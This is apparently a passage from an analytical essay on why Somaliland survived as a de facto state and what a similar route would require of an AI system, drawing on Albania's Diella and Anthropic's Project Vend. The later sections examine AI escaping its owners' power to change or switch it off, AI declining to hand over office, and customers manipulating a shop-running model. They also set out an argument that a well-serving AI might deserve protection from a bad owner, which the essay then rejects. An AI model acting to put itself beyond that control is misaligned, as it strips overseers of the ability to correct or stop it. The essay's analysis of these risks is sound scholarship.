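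Balthasar himself says war was neither necessary nor sufficient for building a state, and a later war shows why he needs that qualification. Muse Bihi Abdi, one of the two ministers who led Egal's forces in 1994, was president when the army shelled Las Anod in 2023. The first war ended with a stronger government, but the second ended with the loss of much of the east. Egal could win over defeated rivals by giving them posts, but offering posts was little use to Bihi against people who rejected the government altogether.

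### Memory, livestock and a weak parent state

The bombing of Hargeisa and Burao in 1988 gave many Isaaq a lasting reason to reject rule from Mogadishu. This helps explain why no president has been able to bargain independence away. But it explains peace inside Somaliland less well, because Isaaq militias fought each other in 1992, when memories of the bombing were freshest.

Memories of the wars of the 1990s may have helped keep the peace. Phillips argued in 2013 that Somalilanders feared war among themselves more than invasion. The fighting had shown them that no clan could dominate the rest, and news from southern Somalia kept reminding them how bad things could get. This fits Silanyo's acceptance of defeat in the 2003 presidential election. However, the evidence is mostly what people said about their own motives, and those in power also benefit from invoking the fear of war.

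The pastoral economy gave armed men less to seize. Herders can move their animals away from a militia, which farmers cannot do with irrigated land. Factions in the south fought over farmland, pumps, food stores, ports and city property, and used the proceeds to pay their followers. The north had fewer such assets, and the bombing had destroyed much of what it had. Southern militias also fought over food aid, but little aid reached the north during the famine in the south.

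Both of the north's civil wars centred on its port and airport, but having so few valuable places may have made a settlement easier to reach. Once the clans had agreed who should control the port at Berbera, they had settled the largest question about public money. Agreeing on who owned thousands of farms and buildings in the south would have taken much longer.

Somalia's weakness is the simplest explanation for Somaliland's survival, as distinct from its internal peace. Barre's army was falling apart well before 1991. It lost 7,000 to 8,000 men in the Ogaden War and suffered a failed coup and mutinies in 1978. By the late 1980s about half its officers came from Barre's own clan, the Marehan. The SNM took Hargeisa and Burao in January 1991 without a decisive battle. Since then, no government in Mogadishu has been able to send an army to Hargeisa.

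Somaliland might not have survived if Somalia had been stronger. Tamil separatists ran checkpoints and much of the administration in Tamil Eelam, a territory in northeast Sri Lanka, until the Sri Lankan army destroyed it in an offensive in 2009. Somaliland's institutions have never had to survive such an offensive. Somalia has made defence agreements with both Turkey and Egypt since 2024, so Somaliland cannot count on it remaining weak.

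### How the explanations fare in other places

The table compares each explanation with four cases. Puntland is a useful comparison because it shares much of Somaliland's herding economy and clan politics but claims autonomy within Somalia rather than independence.

| Explanation | Southern Somalia | Puntland | Somaliland's wars, 1992–96 | Las Anod, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation made elites depend on each other | Fits: armed groups had outside money | Hard to judge without a record of its aid | Fails alone: aid was absent and clans still fought | Partly fits: Hargeisa raised almost no revenue in Sool |
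| War let a strong president centralise power | Fails alone: years of war produced no strong government | Hard to judge | Fits 1994–96; in 1992 war nearly destroyed the government | Fails: force cost the government territory |
| Memory of 1988 | Fits: the south had no such shared experience | Fails as a requirement for regional government | Fails: Isaaq clans fought soon afterwards | Fits: most Dhulbahante did not share the memory |
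| Little to seize | Fits: farms, stores and city property attracted militias | Fits | Partly fits: clans fought over the port and the airport | Fails: Sool is mostly pastoral |
| Weak parent state | Explains the collapse, but not why war continued | Fits: Mogadishu could not impose its rule | Explains why Somaliland survived, but not why it fought | Partly fits: Mogadishu did not lead the attack |

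The wars of 1992 and 1994–96 are the biggest problem for any simple claim that Somaliland had peace because it had no aid, since donors were equally absent during the fighting and the peacemaking. Phillips can reply that isolation helped end the wars because neither side could find a foreign sponsor to keep it fighting. That is plausible for 1992, when Tuur's government ran out of revenue, but less convincing for 1994–96, when Egal paid for his side with local loans and the war still lasted about two years.

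Ridout wrote in 2011 that the northern administrations, including Puntland, worked as de facto states and were in a less dire condition than the south. Puntland had no SNM victory and no bombing of Hargeisa to unite its people, so neither can be necessary for a regional government to form. The two regions shared a mostly pastoral economy, clan institutions that people still used, and distance from the fight over Mogadishu. The comparison is less useful for understanding why Somaliland went further and claimed independence, which the memory of 1988 probably helps explain.

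Las Anod is the clearest case of Somaliland's government failing where local conditions were different. It lost the town in 2023, even though it was still mostly self-funded and Somalia was still weak. The surrounding region, Sool, lay between what DIIS calls two colliding state-building projects, and it lacked the mutual dependence that kept the peace elsewhere in Somaliland.

### How long do de facto states usually last?

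De facto states seem to last longer than scholars once expected. Mylonas (2019), drawing mainly on data collected by the political scientist Adrian Florea, counted 25 that still existed, about two-thirds of the total, and more than ten that had disappeared since 1945. Only three had become recognised states. Nagorno-Karabakh has since disappeared as well.

A count like this can mislead because it treats a territory that broke away three years ago and one that has lasted fifty years equally as survivors. Florea's own 2017 statistical study deals with this by also looking at how long each one lasted. It covers all breakaway territories from 1945 to 2011 and distinguishes between de facto states that persist, lose to their parent state's army, rejoin it through a peace agreement or become fully independent.

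Florea argues that four factors explain much of the difference:

- how much military help the separatists get from outside
- how much they govern
- how divided their movement is
- how many people or groups can block a decision by the parent state's government

Somaliland is unusual on the first factor because it has lasted with very little military help. It has done a lot of governing, and its worst years were also those when its armed movement was most divided. The fourth factor is hard to apply because for much of the 1990s Somalia had no government whose decisions anyone could block. Florea's results are also averages across a few dozen very different territories, so they can show that Somaliland is an exception to a pattern but can't explain why.

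Mylonas argues that the number of great powers in the international system affects where de facto states appear and whether they survive. This may help explain why Somaliland had no patron, since the SNM's war peaked just as the Cold War was ending and the superpowers were losing interest in the Horn. The argument cannot explain why the north and the south turned out so differently, because both were in the same international system.

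In *Degrees of legitimacy*, Nina Caspersen studies whether people accept their governments in Somaliland and in places such as Northern Cyprus and Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova. She notes that outsiders have often dismissed these territories as kleptocracies or foreign puppets. Somaliland is plainly not a puppet. The charge of kleptocracy is harder to reject, given the favours Somaliland's merchants received, but it does not explain why losing candidates and their supporters have accepted election results.

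In a 2015 article on Somaliland, listed in the De facto states research unit's reading list *Internal legitimacy and “earning sovereignty”*, Scott Pegg and Pål Kolstø say the lack of a patron arguably helped the government win acceptance at home, because Somalilanders could combine clan and democratic institutions in their own way. This agrees with Phillips's account of Borama. But one case is not enough to establish that de facto states without patrons generally become more legitimate. Some states without patrons may have disappeared before anyone could study their institutions.

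### Which conditions mattered?

- A parent state unable to retake the territory: well supported. Somalia's army had collapsed, and Somaliland has never had to repel a full-scale attack from Mogadishu.
- Enough local revenue to pay soldiers: well supported. Customs at Berbera kept the government going, and it nearly collapsed in 1992 when it lost the port.
- A settlement that gave defeated rivals a reason to stay: well supported. The Garhajis eventually rejoined the government, but Hargeisa never made a lasting bargain of this kind with most of the Dhulbahante.
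- Fear of another civil war: plausible. It fits the restraint that losing parties have shown since 2003, but the evidence comes mainly from what people say about themselves.
- Little foreign aid in the early years: plausible as a help. It made leaders rely on local support and let them set their own timetable, but it did not prevent two wars.
- Few assets worth seizing: plausible. The main dispute over public money came down to a few places, though people also fought over pasture.
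- Shared memory of 1988: plausible as a reason for independence, doubtful as a reason for peace among clans.
- A president who used war to centralise power: doubtful as a requirement. Egal benefited from war, but Tuur and Bihi lost by it.
- Leaders who had attended the same school: doubtful. Former pupils of Sheikh led both sides in the war of 1994–96.

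## What would the same route require of an AI system?

No AI system governs a population as Somaliland's government does. Albania has come closest in name by giving an AI program called Diella the title of minister, but its Constitutional Court has since ruled that Diella is software without powers of its own. There has therefore been no direct test of whether an AI system could gain lasting authority through local consent and local revenue. The conditions that kept Somaliland's government in place are a reasonable starting point, but applying them to AI is entirely an inference. Eubank, Phillips and Balthasar were not writing about AI, and one territory cannot prove a general rule.

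### Who would be ruling?

AI could take part in government in three ways, and an argument about one may be wrong for the others. An AI system acting on its own account would hold power in its own name, and no person or institution could overrule it. An AI system in delegated office would exercise a defined public power, such as choosing who gets a government contract, that people had given it and could take back. People can also rule through AI, keeping the power themselves and using AI for work that clerks, tax inspectors or soldiers used to do.

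People cannot always tell whether an AI system holds an office or somebody is ruling through the system. A politician who uses AI may prefer to present a decision, especially an unpopular one, as the machine's.

The table turns Somaliland's conditions into tests that could apply to AI.

| Condition | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| A population that wants the authority and can refuse it | People approve it, directly or through bodies they trust, and a refusal would have stopped it |
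| Revenue that depends on consent | The people under its authority pay for it and can hold back payment until they get something in return |
| Acceptance by armed rivals | Groups that could fight it keep to an agreement because they would lose more by fighting |
| Peaceful replacement | The people under its authority can remove whoever rules, and the loser hands over |
| Usefulness to outsiders | Outsiders gain from dealing with it and would lose something if it fell |
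| A claimant unable to take control back | Whoever has an earlier claim to control cannot enforce it |

### What became of Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it as a member of his new cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that it would oversee all public procurement, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". When he presented it to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

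Diella has been slow to gain the promised power. A year after the announcement, it had no staff, budget or ministry, and its role in tenders was unclear and still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Rama kept defending the project, telling the UN General Assembly on 25 September that he had created Diella to make public services more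 accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Meanwhile 39 opposition members of parliament had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, which made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Much of the reasoning is procedural. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that the decrees addressed one man and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them in the abstract.

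The judges described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and they found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The rules on who may hold office therefore did not apply to it, according to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

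So Rama kept Diella, but on terms that contradict his September 2025 announcement, which presented an AI system in delegated office. On the court's account, Albania has a prime minister who uses software. The ruling therefore supports the inference that Diella is a case of people ruling through AI. The judges held that when an institution acts through AI, responsibility stays with the body or official who has the legal power to act. According to the decision, as quoted in 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" such a power.

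### Would people want it, and could they refuse it?

Albanians have never voted on Diella, the AI minister. Rama announced the appointment after winning the 2025 election on a promise to join the European Union by 2030.

People do use it. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a November 2026 video message in Diella's name claimed more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal. That would be a lot for a country of 2.3 million. But the government has an interest in high figures, and even accurate ones would be weak evidence of consent, because people who need a certificate will use whatever portal issues it.

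A lawsuit over Diella's appearance illustrates the difference. Anila Bisha, an actor, had agreed to let the state use her likeness for the assistant on e-Albania. She says she never agreed to become the face and voice of a minister, and she wants €1 million in compensation. The government denies misusing her likeness. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. Bisha's complaint concerns a contract, but people who accept the portal's help with a form have likewise not agreed to be governed by Diella.

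An AI system seeking authority would probably start with limited goodwill. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The share who would accept an AI ruler is probably lower, because trusting a program to translate a letter is much easier than letting it decide who pays which tax. It could be higher where people despise their politicians.

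It may be unfair to demand a free founding vote from AI, because Somaliland did not have one, and many people in Las Anod put up with Hargeisa's rule for years without wanting it. An AI system in delegated office might earn acceptance in the same gradual way, by doing its job well. But toleration in Las Anod ended within days after soldiers fired on protesters, because few people there were loyal to the government. An AI system acting on its own account would have little loyalty anywhere, since it would have no clan behind it and no shared memory of a war.

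### Can it live on what people choose to pay?

Project Vend, a trial by the AI company Anthropic, is the nearest thing to evidence on this condition. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of the Claude model, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

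The model could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices. It also decided what to stock, while Andon Labs handled the physical goods. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, but the shop lost money. The model sold goods below cost and gave away discounts, and employees got it to sell them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price.

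The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave the system customer-tracking software, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It reports that weeks with negative margins largely disappeared, but that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* likewise describes a business that had become profitable but still had legal problems and customers who manipulated it.

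The shop's income did depend on consent, since nobody had to buy anything. On a small scale, its customers did what Somaliland's merchants had done and got favourable terms from someone who needed their money. But President Egal received loans in return for his tax exemptions, while the first version of Claudius often got nothing for its discounts. Needing revenue can make a ruler listen to the people who provide it, but the ruler must also be able to tell a useful bargain from a ruinous one.

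The trial has a more basic limit as evidence about government, because Claudius had no authority over its customers. Governments become accountable by bargaining with taxpayers, who can't simply go elsewhere as a shop's customers can. An AI system acting on its own account might one day earn plenty of money from willing customers without being accountable to the people it governed, if the two groups were different. Oil-exporting states are in a similar position, since their revenue comes from willing buyers abroad and their citizens have no say in the sale.

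An AI system in delegated office can meet the test more easily because it needs no income of its own. If an elected parliament decides each year whether to fund the system, taxpayers keep some control over it through their representatives. Diella would pass in this indirect sense, because the Albanian state pays for it.

### What could it offer an armed rival?

Every AI system runs on machines inside some state's territory, so the armed groups whose acceptance it needs include that state's police and army. An AI system holding delegated office would get their protection with the job, as a human official does. Rama's opponents took their objections to court, as rivals usually do in a functioning state.

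In the AKSHI investigation, prosecutors suspect that kidnappers seized a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. A program that evaluates bids can't be intimidated, but criminals can still threaten the bidders, and the program would then choose fairly among only the companies that had not been frightened off.

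An AI system acting on its own account would have a harder problem than Somaliland's clans did. Under customary law, the clans could settle with one another because each had members who would pay compensation for a death, land it might lose and elders who could hold back its gunmen. An AI system has no relatives to pay for a killing, and in most places it isn't a legal person, so it cannot own property to pay with, sign a contract or answer a lawsuit in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. The Albanian ruling reaches much the same position for Diella and leaves a human official to answer for it, in a role analogous to that of the kin group that pays compensation.

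An AI system's lack of legal personhood is a deeper problem than Somaliland's lack of recognition. Somaliland's ministers could sign a contract with DP World and agree on arbitration even though hardly any government recognized their state. But companies have legal personhood because legislators found it useful, and legislators could decide the same about AI. Later lawmakers could therefore reverse these laws, which deal with AI acting on its own account and do not stop people from ruling through it.

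Rama has a good argument for AI on this ground. He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins", as Ta Nea quotes him. Somalilanders would recognise the difficulty. At Sheikh in 1992, both sides accepted Gadabuursi mediators partly because they had no stake in the quarrel. An AI official has no relatives, so it might be acceptable to clans that would never trust each other's candidates.

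The people who build and run an AI system still have relatives they may favour, so the system may not be neutral. Experts quoted in 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) point out that an AI official depends on the humans who operate it, and in Albania those humans work for an agency under investigation for favouring a criminal group. The Gadabuursi mediators were neutral, but they also had their own standing to lose if the peace failed. An AI adviser could still help mediators, but people would have to provide the guarantees.

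### How would anyone replace it?

Replacing an AI system is technically easier than replacing a president. Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Vend on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later switched to better models without an election or a disputed result. But Anthropic made that change as the owner, and the customers had no vote. A replacement that only the owner can order does not meet the condition.

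In Albania voters can remove Rama, and a new prime minister could then switch Diella off. That is enough when people rule through AI, because it is the people who need to be removable. An AI system with real delegated powers would need something more specific, such as a fixed term and a vote in parliament on whether to renew it. Without an end date, an arrangement that everyone calls temporary can last a very long time, as the Guurti's has.

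Dependence could also make an AI system hard to replace. Diella's latest version is supposed to let people ask for a document in ordinary language without finding the service or filling in the forms themselves. If the offices that once did this work close and their staff leave, a parliament that wanted to withdraw the system would have to rebuild them first. Nothing suggests that Albania has reached this point, but the risk is a reason to ask, before giving an AI system a public role, who would do its work if it were withdrawn.

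A system like Diella, which processes tenders, would probably not resist a handover of power. It has no militia or party, and it doesn't fear prison after leaving office, which is one reason human rulers cling to power. This is less certain for an AI system acting on its own account. By definition, nobody above it could order the handover, so the outcome would depend entirely on how the system chose to behave. Somaliland at least had the precedent of Silanyo accepting defeat by 80 votes, and could expect the next loser to know about it.

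### Is being useful enough?

Usefulness to outsiders is the easiest condition for AI to meet. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shop made a profit selling people things they wanted. Some Albanians and foreign observers hope that Diella will help Albania join the European Union, which has made progress against corruption one of its main requirements.

Somaliland's experience should temper any conclusion from this, because Western governments saw no need to recognise a partner whose cooperation they already had. People who benefit from an AI system are in the same or a stronger position, since they can pay for the service or own the system without granting it any authority. Its usefulness gives them a reason to keep it running, but not to obey it.

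For people ruling through AI, being useful to outsiders may even weaken accountability at home. A government that offers foreign companies cheap electricity and land for data centres could earn income that doesn't come from its citizens. The Emirati base near Berbera is a modest precedent, because most Somalilanders had no part in the deal.

### The condition that AI should not meet

Somaliland has lasted above all because Somalia could not send an army to retake it. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of Somalia is whoever has the right to change it or switch it off. That may be the company that made it, the institution that uses it, or a government with legal authority over both. If none of them could do so, people would have lost control of the system.

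None of the trials of 2025 and 2026 came close to this. In both Project Vend and Albania, the claimant's control was part of the design. Anthropic kept changing Project Vend's set-up while it was running. Albania's Constitutional Court said that institutions must supervise any AI they use to exercise public power, and must be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated or compromised its data.

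The Somaliland route therefore conflicts with human oversight only at this point. An AI system could in principle win a vote, operate on a budget that taxpayers control and leave office on time while people kept the ability to stop it. But to copy the condition that did most for Somaliland's survival, it would have to remove that ability.

Courts and parliaments can restrain an AI system's abusive owner and still keep the power to stop the system. The argument for putting the system beyond its owner's control is that control is only as good as the person who has it. Siad Barre's government had a legal claim to Hargeisa and used it to bomb the city, so his successors' weakness protected the people who lived there. An AI system that served a population well might likewise deserve protection from a bad owner. But Somalilanders, who wanted protection from Mogadishu, later gained the power to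 vote out their own rulers. They would have no such remedy if an AI system beyond everyone's control turned out badly.

An AI system in delegated office can also have stable authority without this condition, as long as those who could revoke that authority see good reasons not to. Parliaments, for example, could take back the powers they have given to central banks, but they seldom do because they expect to regret it.

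### Governments that do not need their people

Eubank argued that aid would have freed Somaliland's rulers from having to bargain with taxpayers, and political scientists have long argued the same about oil. AI could have a similar effect. This is the most serious objection to expecting accountable government from AI, and it mainly concerns people who rule through AI.

Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 it spends from taxes on ordinary people's work. If a tenth of them refuse to pay, it loses $9 and has to listen. Now suppose AI does most of the work, the companies that own it pay the $90, and ordinary people pay only $10. The same refusal now costs the government $1, so people have lost most of their bargaining power even if they are just as angry.

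AI could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a ruler who has it still needs clerks, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, as some of President Tuur's troops did in 1992. A ruler whose administration and weapons ran on AI would not face that risk.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI with oil wealth. They argue that once AI can replace workers, states and companies will lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people, as some oil-rich governments already have. Their remedies include spreading AI widely, so that people remain economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before that happens.

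*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, makes the broader claim that small improvements in AI could slowly remove human influence over the main systems of society, without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI. Ordinary incentives would be enough, because each institution would find it cheaper or safer to rely on AI than on people.

The works differ, at least in emphasis, on who ends up in charge. In Drago and Laine's account, the winners are the people and organisations that control the AI, so people rule through AI. Kulveit and his co-authors consider an outcome in which human influence shrinks generally, so that even those at the top may no longer steer the institutions they nominally run. They describe how people ruling through AI might drift towards AI systems acting on their own account, without anybody having decided on it.

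*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such gradual accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is worth questioning, because people who are losing their income and their say would probably notice, and they could vote, strike or riot while they still had some power. In Somaliland, protests in Borama, in a region with little weight in the government, got an official ceremony cancelled. However, such resistance works best early, and a slow change may never offer an obvious moment to begin.

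The evidence about oil is also more mixed than the comparison suggests. Norway was a democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and it remains one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a much longer period than earlier studies and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had kept.

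If Andersen and Ross are right, AI's effect on government depends on who collects the profits. A ruler who controlled them directly would resemble the oil governments of the 1980s, but if many firms and households shared them, the ruler would still have to ask for taxes. Both findings also suggest that existing institutions matter a great deal. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so this is still a forecast.

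Somaliland's own history fits the argument. The government gave in within days to the merchants of Berbera, whose duties it needed, but not to the people of Las Anod, whose region paid it almost nothing. This contrast proves little by itself, because clan loyalties and the government's claim to the 1960 border also explain its conduct in Las Anod.

The Somaliland case also corrects the argument in one respect, because the taxpayers with the most influence there were a few rich merchants. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would still have to keep those companies content, much as Egal had to keep his lenders content. Everyone else might lose out, as people did in Somaliland when big importers got tax exemptions and rice was expensive. The case therefore suggests, though neither work claims this, that the more likely danger is a government accountable to very few people.

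### Do chips and electricity amount to a patron?

Somaliland managed without a patron, but an AI system needs advanced chips, a lot of electricity and buildings to house the machines, all of which are inside recognised states. An AI system acting on its own account could have Somaliland's kind of independence only if that independence were compatible with relying on recognised states for these things.

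One can argue that buying things is different from receiving protection. Somaliland imports most of its food and fuel and had its banknotes printed in London, but nobody calls Britain its patron for that reason. Suppliers can also be replaced, as when Dahabshiil replaced Barclays as its bank.

But Somaliland could lose any single supplier and go on existing, because the port, the pasture and the people were already there. An AI system stops running without power and chips. It would depend on its host more completely than Abkhazia depends on Russia, since Abkhazia would still have inhabitants and some kind of local authority if the Russian troops left. The host also has legal authority over the land where the machines stand, which a patron lacks. Russia supports Abkhazia while Georgia claims it, but an AI system's supporter and claimant would be the same state, and that state would have made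 no promise to keep the system running.

An AI system acting on its own account would therefore be more dependent than the word "patron" suggests, because its hosts would control where it runs and also enforce the rules there. This is good for oversight, and the system could not take the self-reliant route as long as its hosts were willing and able to use their authority.

For people ruling through AI, the answer depends on how much of the state they have handed over to it. If Microsoft or OpenAI withdrew its technology, Albania would lose a chatbot and some convenience. But a government that had replaced its tax office and much of its police with AI running in another country would need that country's continued permission to collect revenue and keep order. That country would be something very like a patron, though the government might not have realized this when it signed the contract.
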